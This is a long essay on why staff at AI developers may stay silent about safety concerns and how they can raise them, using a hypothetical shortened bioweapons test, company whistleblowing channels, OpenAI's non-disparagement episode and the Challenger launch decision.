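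A whole group, even a powerful one, can stay quiet because each member believes nobody else is worried. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of mid-sized American companies and found that they tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their doubts about strategy. Directors who underestimated this were less likely to voice their own doubts, and struggling companies kept strategies that much of the board privately questioned.

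Employees can stay silent even without fear of punishment if they underestimate how many colleagues share their concern. For example, six people on a team of ten might think a bioweapons test is too short, but each will object only if at least three others agree. If each believes that only one other person is worried, nobody objects, and everyone takes the silence as proof that the test is fine. An anonymous poll would show that six people are worried, and all six would then be willing to speak.

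Something similar may have happened with security at the AI companies. Gladstone AI reported to the State Department in 2024 that many of the companies' technical staff privately thought the defences at many labs were too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their models (Perrigo). These staff may also have raised the problem at work, but the report shows that a judgement can be common without being public. After more than 1,300 employees signed the letter of July 2026, few can think they are alone in worrying about AI, but they can still be wrong about how many colleagues have doubts about an upcoming launch.

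### How organisations bind people

Loyalty develops naturally among people who like each other and their work, but some organisations also encourage it deliberately. A high-commitment organisation binds its members through shared mission, identity and sacrifice as well as pay. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied extreme examples in *Commitment and Community* (1972), which compared nine American utopian communities that lasted at least 25 years with 21 that did not, all from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

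The nine made more use of practices that bound members to the group. Members gave up comforts such as alcohol, which Kanter called sacrifice, and handed over property they could not reclaim if they left, which she called investment. They loosened their ties to outsiders, and in some communities to their own families, while shared work and ritual drew them closer to one another. They also submitted to the group's criticism and came to see its leaders and beliefs as a source of meaning greater than themselves.

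Kanter was explaining why communities survived, not why their members kept quiet. Later work also narrows her argument. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) examined 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that demanding greater sacrifices from members was associated with longer survival in religious communes but not in secular ones. Sacrifice may bind people only when they already share a belief that makes sense of it.

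In *Culture as Social Control* (1996), Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman argued that companies with strong cultures rely on some of the same psychology as cults and religious orders. People who choose to take part, one small step at a time, come to feel responsible for the result. Leaders constantly signal what matters, colleagues show approval or disapproval, and people who fit in get recognition. This kind of control suits work that nobody can specify in advance, such as research, because staff who share the company's norms will supervise themselves and each other, and may feel quite free while doing so.

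O'Reilly and Chatman brought together earlier research and did not test how much dissent such companies suppress. Under their argument, a strong culture could also encourage dissent if its norms require people to challenge bad ideas. The effect depends on which behaviour earns approval, and an employee can find that out by looking at what happened to the last few people who objected to something expensive.

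The firms in this research that most resemble AI developers are the nearly 200 young Silicon Valley technology firms that James Baron and Michael Hannan followed from the mid-1990s. They asked founders how they had planned to attract, select and manage staff. Founders with a "commitment" model wanted people to feel they belonged to a family, hired for cultural fit and left control largely to peers. Those with a "star" model hired exceptionally talented people and offered them challenging work and autonomy. Firms founded on the commitment model were less likely to fail, so a founder can have good commercial reasons to choose a model that also makes it harder for employees to disagree.

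Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that more employees left when firms changed their original organizational model. The departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, who had joined a different kind of company. OpenAI's change from a non-profit research laboratory to a business selling popular products seems to fit this pattern, as does the disappointment of people who joined for its original mission.

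### How well this describes AI developers

The best explanation for employees' silence is their belief in the company's mission. Vox's Kelsey Piper wrote in 2024 that people discussed OpenAI with near-religious fervour because it aimed to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, and not only because its products were often very cool (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). Many employees thought AGI was possible within about ten years. Employees who believe in this mission and fall out with the company risk losing both their salary and their part in what they regard as the most important project in history.

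Equity, meaning shares or similar stakes that employees receive as part of their pay, can also discourage them from raising concerns. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal and Equilar figures repeated by Particle News. Future awards give employees more reason to stay than money they have already earned, and those who fear being dismissed for speaking up stand to lose these awards.

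Friendship and secrecy also make it harder to speak up. People in the field often already know one another, as Coxon and Benton did from their Olympiad team, so an objection at work can cause awkwardness in their social lives. Because of confidentiality, employees who doubt their own reasoning cannot freely describe the problem to a knowledgeable friend outside the company. The people best able to check that reasoning are colleagues, who share the employee's incentives and may have made the decision in question.

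There is also strong evidence that AI researchers can leave more easily than the people of Kanter's communities, who often had nowhere comparable to go. Rival companies compete to hire AI researchers. OpenAI even dropped its rule that new employees must work six months before their equity begins to vest (become theirs), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). In February 2024, long-serving staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2022. Sherwood News argued that this left them rich and in demand, and may have contributed to several resignations. Equity can keep people at a company until they can sell it, and then make it easier for them to leave. Long-serving employees may therefore leave because they can afford to, rather than out of disappointed idealism.

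These companies do not forbid talk of disaster. Hubinger and Marks, for example, published their fears about AI while working at Anthropic. But saying that AI might kill everyone offends nobody in particular, whereas telling a vice-president in front of colleagues that the test they approved is inadequate breaks several of Detert and Edmondson's rules. A company can therefore debate catastrophe openly while its employees say almost nothing about flaws in the tests their managers approved.

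Strong attachment to a group may even produce dissent. The psychologist Dominic Packer (2008) argued that people who identify strongly with a group will challenge its norms when they think those norms are harming it, because they care what happens to it. Weakly attached members have less reason to object and may keep quiet or drift away. Packer and Alison Chasteen (2010) tested this with students. Those who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent from one of its norms when the researchers had them think about harm to the group, but not when they thought about harm to individuals.

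The students were only saying what they would be willing to do, and had no careers at stake. Still, the finding makes loyalty a more complicated cause of silence than fear. An employee who thinks the mission is to make AI safe can see an objection to a rushed test as a service to it, while a colleague who thinks the mission is to reach AGI before a careless rival may see the same objection as sabotage. Both are loyal, so a manager who wants to hear from them would do better to say that an unsafe launch counts as a failure of the mission than to ask them to be less loyal.

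### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Piper revealed the terms on 17 May, days after Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the terms would have prohibited even criticism based on publicly known facts.

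On 22 May Vox published documents showing how the company got people to sign. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, learned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

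One man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the sales a private company arranges so that people can turn its shares into cash. This threat was nearly as serious, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange and a person shut out of these sales could own valuable shares with no way to sell them. Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure, but did not say how many.

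Kokotajlo left in April without signing, and expected to lose equity that he estimated was at least about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote in an online discussion that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was a little scared of media attention. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's secrets.

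The day after Piper's article, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which gave that company broad power to cancel vested units. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because executives do sign papers they have not read closely. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

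Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the contract. It also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms, except where they were mutual, and remove them from its standard exit papers. This meant Kokotajlo would keep the equity he had expected to lose. OpenAI did not promise that critics could always take part in share sales, but a spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that the company didn't expect this to change.

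The clause lasted about five years, and OpenAI abandoned it six days after the first article. An employee could fairly conclude that publicity works better than internal complaint. By Kwon's account, the company may already have been correcting its documents, but its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring. The anger of current staff, which Vox's sources called a firestorm, probably also mattered, since OpenAI had to keep those employees. The speed of the reversal therefore doesn't show how much of it was due to the press and how much to employees.

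OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity. If so, the threat alone was enough to make people sign. The threat also affected current employees, who might otherwise have learned why former colleagues had left. They could hear only polite farewells, and could reasonably assume that those colleagues had been content. The incorporation papers also let the company, at its sole discretion, reduce the vested equity of any employee it dismissed to zero. An employee who had read that clause would have had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the people who could dismiss them.

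### Quiet penalties and traced leaks

OpenAI's contract was unusual because it put the threat in writing. People who work at these companies seem to expect retaliation that is harder to prove. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has interviewed current and former insiders. One of them predicts in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know the company's whistleblowing procedure well and felt uncomfortable even asking about it.

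Managers at a research company have many such penalties available. They can leave someone out of a meeting, move them to a duller project or give their experiments less computing power, and each has an innocent explanation. Leike said that his safety team at OpenAI was sometimes "struggling for compute", which he presented as a sign of the company's priorities, not as a punishment. A researcher who lost computing power soon after objecting to a launch could not easily tell whether the cause was priorities or punishment, and neither could a colleague, who might become more careful about objecting.

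AIWI does not say how many insiders it interviewed, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. People who distrust their employer are also more likely to talk to such a group. The quotations show that some insiders have these fears, but not that the fears are common or correct. AIWI itself had the impression that the whistleblowing system at one or more of the companies was acceptable. A larger AIWI survey of frontier company staff, designed with Coventry University, covers barriers to speaking up. Its respondents will be volunteers, so it may be better evidence of what the barriers are than of how many people face them.

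The second insider's discomfort matters even if few people share it, because someone afraid to ask how the hotline works will not use it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives another reason for distrust at OpenAI, where reports went through the same legal team that would have to defend the company. According to the article, one AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Employees there who heard about the letter would be unlikely to feel encouraged to ask questions.

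Companies also look for the sources of leaks. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more. OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking, after he had sent his security memo to the board. By his account, the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and sharing it was normal practice. His is the only detailed account, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired him for leaking or because it found him inconvenient.

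A search for leakers can silence employees who have no intention of leaking. If an engineer sends a manager a memo about the shortened test and a newspaper later describes the same problem, the engineer is an obvious suspect, even if a colleague on another team was the source. An engineer who expects this may raise the matter only in conversation, which the manager can more easily forget, or may not raise it at all. The companies do have real secrets to protect, and many of the employees most worried about AI want them protected better, because a thief who stole a powerful model could remove its safeguards.

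## How to choose a channel and put the case

An employee who decides to speak still has to work out what to ask for, whom to ask and how long to wait for an answer. Suppose a manager tells the engineer's team on Monday 1 March 2027 that its bioweapons test, due to start that day, will run for one week instead of six. The company plans to release the model to the public on Thursday 11 March.

The engineer could file an anonymous report that afternoon or write directly to the chief executive. Either message would arrive early, but the engineer could tell the reader little more than that the test is too short, and the reader would have to find out the rest. A day or two of preparation is worth the delay, though a week would use up most of the time left.

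### Write it down and have someone check it

The engineer should start with a note that separates what happened from what the engineer thinks it means. The manager's message, the old test plan and the new one are facts. The engineer is inferring that the shorter test will miss something dangerous, and would only be guessing that executives want to bury the risk, since nobody has told the engineer why the date moved. A reader who catches one wrong guess may stop trusting the facts around it.

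The engineer needs evidence for this inference. Suppose the team's records show that the full test of the previous model found 12 serious problems, only 4 of them in the first week. A one-week test would have missed the other 8. The engineer should also check the records for earlier models, including any for which the full test found nothing new after the first week.

People under time pressure easily leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Managers then compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, also counted the flights without damage and found that seals had suffered heat damage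 on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

It is safer for the engineer to write the note on the company's own systems, although they will lose access to it if they are later dismissed. OpenAI counts taking documents outside its IT system as misconduct, "unless protected by law", along with using communication channels it has not approved. A private list of dates, with nothing confidential in it, carries less risk than a private copy of the note. Anyone who expects a dispute should talk to a lawyer before copying anything else.

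The best colleague to check the note is someone who already has access to the details and knows things the engineer doesn't. Here, that is someone who works on the filters that block dangerous answers. She goes through the 8 problems the short test would have missed and finds that new filters would have stopped 5. The other 3 all came from a two-week exercise in which biologists work with the model, and the new schedule drops that exercise. The engineer now has a smaller concern and a much stronger argument for it. If the filters had stopped all 8, the engineer could reasonably have let the matter go.

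Asking an outside expert is riskier. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote to its oversight bodies that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argue that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if experienced researchers and their employer can disagree this badly about the rules, an employee should get written permission before discussing a confidential test with another organisation, unless the law already protects the conversation.

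### Name the decision and its owner

"The test is too short" describes a problem but doesn't name a decision that anyone could change. The decision at issue is to release the model to everyone on 11 March. The head of the testing team can't reverse that decision, but may know who made it.

It is worth some effort to find the person who can act on a concern. James Detert, Ethan Burris and colleagues (2013) studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when employees took their ideas to the unit's leader, who could act on them, and worse when employees took them to co-workers with little power to change anything. The study can't rule out that people in struggling units complain to each other more. Still, an engineer who spends a week telling sympathetic teammates about the test has used most of the time before launch without telling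 anyone who could delay it.

Employees can't always tell who owns a decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the deployment plans that follow from it. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility, evaluates research, projects and collaborations. The council is a sensible place to ask, but it may not have set the launch date of a project it reviews. An engineer who doesn't know who did can ask the manager a neutral question: who approved the 11 March launch date, and did they know what the longer test had found last time?

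The engineer also has to decide what to request. Restoring all six weeks would push the release into mid-April. But the biologists' exercise is the only part of the test that still worries the engineer, and it could run from Monday 8 March to Sunday 21 March. The company could then release the model on Wednesday 24 March, 13 days late. Or it could keep the original date and give only vetted customers access until the exercise is over. Offering both options lets the executive choose the less disruptive one, and either would deal with the three problems that the filters would not have stopped.

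### Put the case

Executives can attend to only a few of the problems their staff want solved. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford argued that the success of "issue selling" therefore depends partly on how the person raising an issue presents it, whom they involve and whether they raise it publicly or privately. The article was theoretical, but in 2001 Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues examined 82 accounts of issue selling by managers at a hospital. The managers described linking an issue to goals their superiors already had, breaking a big request into smaller steps, involving people whose support they needed and choosing when to act. An engineer with ten days has little choice about timing but can do the rest. The accounts are the managers' own explanations of why they succeeded or failed, so they are better evidence of what experienced people try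 than of what works.

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris used one field study and two experiments to compare how managers react to employees who challenge existing practices and employees who speak up in support of them. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They also saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, which explained much of the difference.

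Supportive suggestions also require less change from a manager, so Burris's results do not show that the engineer can make a serious objection welcome by wording it nicely. The biologists' exercise is part of the company's own established test, so the engineer can honestly present it that way. Calling the launch plan "broadly great" would be dishonest, and a busy executive might remember only that part.

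Appeals to principle can also help. David Mayer and colleagues (2019) studied employees who tried to get their companies to act on social issues. Their paper, *The Money or the Morals?*, reports that moral language worked better when employees tied it to the company's own values or mission. Frontier developers publish a lot about their missions, so an engineer has plenty to cite. One sentence about the mission is probably enough, since an executive who moved a launch date may hear a longer appeal as an accusation.

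Colleagues can help an idea succeed after leaders first reject it. Patricia Satterstrom, Michaela Kerrissey and Julia DiBenigno (2021) followed ideas that staff in a healthcare organisation raised with people above them. Some ideas that leaders had rejected went ahead later because teammates raised them again, developed them or showed that they could work. In experiments by Kristin Bain and colleagues (2021), when someone repeated a colleague's idea and gave the colleague credit, observers thought more highly of both people. Neither study involved a dispute over a dangerous product days before its release.

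The engineer's most useful ally is the colleague who checked the filters, because she can confirm something the engineer can't. Ten more signatures from people who have only read the engineer's note would show that the worry is widespread but add no evidence about the model, and they might make the executive feel cornered. If several people speak, each should say what they know first-hand.

The engineer's message could be as short as this: "On the last model, the first week of this test caught 4 of 12 serious problems. Our new filters would have stopped 5 of the other 8. We found the last 3 in the two-week exercise with biologists, which the new schedule drops. I don't know whether this model has similar problems. Could we hold the general release until 24 March and run the exercise, or limit access to vetted customers until it's done? The exercise would have to start on Monday, so could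 you let me know by noon on Friday?"

Managers can reject a safety concern even when the case for it is good. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers gave a specific limit, recommending against any launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven people on board died the next morning. Employees who raise a concern therefore need to know where they can take it next if it is rejected.

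### OpenAI's routes

At OpenAI, the engineer's objection would clearly count as a safety concern, because the policy of 12 January 2026 gives "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" as an example (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The company's earlier policy had no obvious place for an employee who thought a permitted launch was reckless, because in October 2024 OpenAI (2024) listed AI safety as a matter of "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies".

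OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion, and asks anyone who disagrees with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasoning and a meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The engineer can't judge the executive's intentions, but can find out whether the debate covered the 3 problems that matter. If nobody mentioned them, the engineer has a stronger complaint than disagreement, because OpenAI's review depends partly on whether the decision makers had enough information. The head of testing can't just sympathise, because managers must pass concerns on promptly.

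The engineer can also go to the Compliance team at any time, without waiting for a manager to refuse. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages and that has run around the clock since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the sender, and the two sides can exchange messages through the line. But if only five people know enough to write the report, the executive may still guess which of them did. Anonymity also makes it harder to meet the experts and argue about filters.

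OpenAI sets deadlines only for misconduct reports. It aims to confirm receipt within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. Safety concerns get a review instead of a formal investigation. Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but doesn't say how long that could take.

Reporting the shortened test as misconduct, to get the deadlines for such reports, is legitimate if the engineer has reason to believe that someone intentionally broke an AI safety policy or a law. Otherwise it is dangerous, because OpenAI does not protect people who make claims they know to be false or misleading. It would also achieve little here, since an update on a report made on 1 March would be due by 31 March, 20 days after the launch. The engineer would do better to describe the facts and ask Compliance whether the Preparedness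 Framework requires the longer test. The answer may depend on the date, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was changing its rules.

Reaching the board is harder to plan. In a 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or board committee (Future of Life Institute). The 2026 policy offers no direct route, so the engineer would have to ask Compliance, preferably in writing, to send the matter to the board's committee.

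OpenAI staff can also send complaints about "friction" to a company email address. Senior leaders review the messages, and Sam Altman or the company's president, Greg Brockman, sometimes steps in, according to NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?*. Complaints sent there have led to changes such as a pilot scheme for parking spaces, though a former team leader who had received dozens of them called them disruptive. The address could get the engineer's concern read quickly, but it is meant for bottlenecks and other things that slow the company down, so a request to slow a launch would be an odd use of it. OpenAI also doesn't include it among its routes for safety concerns.

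### Anthropic's routes

Anthropic describes three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. An engineer whose concern is a matter of judgement can raise it in the forum, but Anthropic doesn't say publicly who has to reply to a post there, or when.

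Anthropic published a written procedure for the anonymous channel in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. An employee who is unsure can make informal contact first, which does not start an investigation. Employees can make a formal report by email or through a hotline run by an outside company, NAVEX. Informal contact suits the engineer on 2 March, who is still unsure whether the shorter test breaks a commitment, but an employee who wants an investigation has to say so and make the report formal.

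Reports at Anthropic go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) came out. At that time, reports about the officer's own conduct went to the company's president. The version of Anthropic's framework that took effect on 8 July 2026 promises staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so this rule alone does not guarantee a recipient from outside management.

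That choice matters in the engineer's case because the officer helps approve deployments. A complaint that the company is about to deploy a model on too little evidence could go to someone who approved the deployment. An engineer at Anthropic should therefore find out who signed off on 11 March before choosing a recipient.

The scope of the channel is a bigger obstacle. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other kinds of wrongdoing fall under other policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. Since February 2026 the Responsible Scaling Policy has also contained fewer firm promises. Anthropic now describes its safety goals as public targets, "not hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports, which regularly assess how dangerous its models are, and says it will either keep to the risk mitigations as described in them or track and report noteworthy changes. If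 a Risk Report had described the six-week test, the engineer could argue that the company had to disclose a cut to one week. But a test is arguably not a mitigation, and even if it were, the company could comply by reporting the change after the launch.

Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to comply with SB 53, California's AI law. An engineer who thinks the shortened test violates this framework may have a stronger complaint than one who relies on the voluntary policy, but Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for the voluntary policy. The engineer should ask which channel covers complaints about the framework.

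Anthropic commits to investigating noncompliance reports "promptly" but sets no deadline. Its board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. The quarterly updates could help directors notice that employees keep raising the same problem, but a report made on 1 March might not appear in one until after the model it concerns is public.

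An employee whose objection alleges no breach can still get it to Anthropic's directors another way. When the company drafts a Risk Report, it asks staff to criticize the methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive that criticism before they approve the report, and afterwards they pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. This is the best channel at Anthropic for someone who thinks a permitted test is too weak. But the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release, so this channel helps only if a draft is open for comment or the new model is different enough to need its own analysis.

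### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Employees at other developers may have to look for their company's policy on its internal site. In December 2025, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta among the companies that had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. A month later, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies, though there were few others to compare it with.

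Google DeepMind relies on its parent company, Google, whose Code of Conduct names channels for concerns, forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In its survey answers, Google DeepMind said its internal policies cover credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. It also chose the survey's strictest option on timing, which requires an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, with a right to escalate inside the company and to regulators if the company misses a deadline.

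xAI told the institute that it had a policy but did not make it public. Of the kinds of concern the institute asked about, it ticked only violations of laws and regulations, so the engineer's objection might fall outside the policy altogether. It named managers, the legal department, human resources and government authorities as recipients, and gave no deadlines. These are the companies' own descriptions from 2025, and nobody outside can check how closely daily practice matches them.

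Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lets employees use the company's existing reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, to raise concerns about the framework or AI governance more broadly, not just to report breaches. An employee at any of these companies would benefit from asking, before an emergency, whether the policy covers a decision that is lawful but seems too dangerous, who receives such a report, and how soon they must answer.

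### Getting an answer before the launch

Even if the engineer had used a formal channel on the first day, no published deadline would have guaranteed a decision in time.

| Route, used on Monday 1 March | Promised timing | Could it change the launch on 11 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the executive who set the date | None | Yes, in a single conversation |
| OpenAI: safety concern to Compliance | None | Yes, if Compliance treats it as urgent |
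| OpenAI: misconduct report | Receipt confirmed by 3 March, update by 31 March | Only if OpenAI acts well before its deadline |
| Anthropic: informal contact | None, and no investigation | It could settle which rule applies |
| Anthropic: formal noncompliance report | "Prompt" investigation, quarterly board updates | Yes, if the test breaks a commitment and the investigation is fast |
| Google DeepMind: formal report | Receipt confirmed by 8 March, update by 31 March, outcome by 30 May | Only if the company acts well before its deadlines |
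| xAI: report to the legal department | None | Unclear, since the policy may cover only breaches of law |

Asking the executive directly is fastest because the executive can change the date. But it exposes the engineer most and depends on one person's willingness to listen. A formal channel creates a record and brings in people who did not make the decision, but each of them needs time to understand the test.

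The engineer should therefore work backwards from the launch. Suppose customers and partners will receive their final instructions on Tuesday 9 March, after which changes will be much harder to make, and Compliance needs four business days to consult experts and reach the Safety Advisory Group. If the engineer sends the request to the executive on Wednesday 3 March and waits until Friday for a reply before contacting Compliance, the review will end on Thursday 11 March, the day of the launch. If the engineer contacts both on Wednesday, it will end on the 9th.

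If the engineer goes to the executive and Compliance at the same time, the executive may feel that the engineer has reported them before giving them a chance to answer. The engineer can soften this by telling the executive openly about going to Compliance, and by explaining to Compliance that the executive has the request and may well resolve it. With three months to spare, it would be better to let the executive answer first. An engineer who fears retaliation might reasonably skip the direct request and ask Compliance to put the question without saying who raised it.

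A deadline for a reply works best when it follows from the project's schedule. The engineer asks for a reply by noon on Friday 5 March because the biologists have to start on Monday, which the executive can check. "Answer by Friday or I'll take this further" sets the same deadline but turns the request into a test of wills. If Friday noon passes without a reply, the engineer should write to Compliance again that afternoon, include the original message and the date of the request, and say that nobody has replied. The follow-up should also say when the decision becomes hard to change, because a compliance officer who sees only "concern about testing" can't know that a review finished on 12 March would be too late.

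A refusal that comes with reasons needs more thought than no reply. The executive might say that another team has already run the biologists' exercise on a nearly identical version of the model and found nothing. The engineer should ask to see those results, or ask the colleague who checked the filters to look at them, and should drop the objection if they are sound. If the executive says only that the launch is too important to move, the 3 problems are still unanswered, and the engineer has good reason to ask Compliance to escalate the matter.

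If the company launches on 11 March anyway, the exercise can still begin on 8 March and finish ten days after the release. The engineer can ask the executive to agree in writing, before anyone sees the results, on which findings would lead the company to restrict access to the model.

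## How managers and companies should handle a concern

The executive who moved the launch date receives the engineer's message on Wednesday 3 March, eight days before the release. The executive has commercial reasons for the date, knows things about the launch that the engineer doesn't, and may feel accused. The company still needs the executive to make a sound decision by Friday, and it needs the engineer to be willing to write again the next time something looks wrong.

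### From the first reply to the last check

An executive's first reply to an engineer's concern can be one line, sent the same day: "Thanks, I've read this and will answer by noon on Friday." Without a reply, the engineer can't tell whether the executive is busy or hostile. The reply shouldn't defend the launch date, because the executive doesn't yet know exactly what the objection is.

An executive who hears a concern from an engineer should restate it in their own words and have the engineer correct it until they agree on the wording. Suppose the executive writes, "You think one week isn't long enough to test a model," and the engineer answers that one week might be fine if it included an exercise with biologists. Without that exchange, the executive could spend a day collecting examples of safe models that had only a week of testing, which wouldn't address the engineer's concern.

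The executive also has to check who can decide, since partners may have signed contracts for 11 March that only the chief executive can break. A manager who can't act on a concern should pass it to someone who can the same day, tell the engineer who now has it, and remain responsible until that person confirms they have taken it on.

Someone who understands the test and has no stake in the date should look at the evidence by Thursday. A biosecurity specialist who works on a different model would do. The colleague who checked the filters knows more but has already formed a view, and the head of testing carried out the order to shorten the test. Independent experts are scarce in a company where nearly everyone owns shares, so the engineer should be able to suggest names too.

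The executive should then decide and give written reasons. They might write that the general release will wait until 24 March because nobody has shown that the filters stop the 3 problems that only the biologists found last time. Or they might refuse and cite the test results that justify it. Writing the reasons down is a useful check, because it is harder to sign a reason like "our partners are expecting it" than to say it in a meeting. If the review can't finish before the launch, the executive must decide separately whether the launch waits for it, because otherwise the company will have rejected the concern without anyone deciding to.

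The engineer should hear the decision directly, and hear again when the company has done what it promised. If the executive has to leave something out because it's confidential, they can at least say so.

Retaliation may come months after an engineer raises a concern, so someone outside the engineer's reporting line should check more than once. Each time, they should ask the engineer how things have gone and compare the engineer's projects, ratings and computing time with those of similar colleagues. A single check in April would miss a poor rating in July or a lost promotion in September.

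### Who has to prove what

An executive can follow all these steps and still decide badly by asking the engineer to prove that the new model is dangerous. The engineer can't do that, because the proof would have to come from the exercise the company cancelled.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA against launching Challenger in the cold. When NASA officials objected by phone, Thiokol's managers left the call for what they said would be five minutes and stayed off for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation against launching, then joined three other managers in supporting the launch, and nobody asked the engineers to vote.

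Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That night, he said, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the seals would fail, and they couldn't. No shuttle had ever flown in such cold, so the evidence they needed did not exist.

The engineers were free to speak, and their managers heard them. But NASA was Thiokol's customer, no independent reviewer examined the argument, and the officials who gave the final approval never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

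The sociologist Diane Vaughan complicated this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers and engineers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years of successful flights, and that the argument for delay did not meet their usual standard of evidence. In her view, the managers did not knowingly gamble with lives. If she is right, honest people can reverse the burden of proof without noticing, so a company should decide in advance who has to prove what.

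A company can't let every objector stop a launch. A reasonable rule is that an employee must describe a specific way that things could go wrong and give some evidence for it. Those who want to proceed must then show why the risk is acceptable. The cost of waiting matters too. Suppose a 13-day delay would cost $10 million, and a serious problem that the company missed could do $2 billion of damage. The delay is worth it if there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that it will lead the company to find and fix such a problem. These figures are invented and real ones would be rough, but an executive who writes down estimates has to state how likely they think the danger is, and the employee can then dispute that estimate.

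### What research supports

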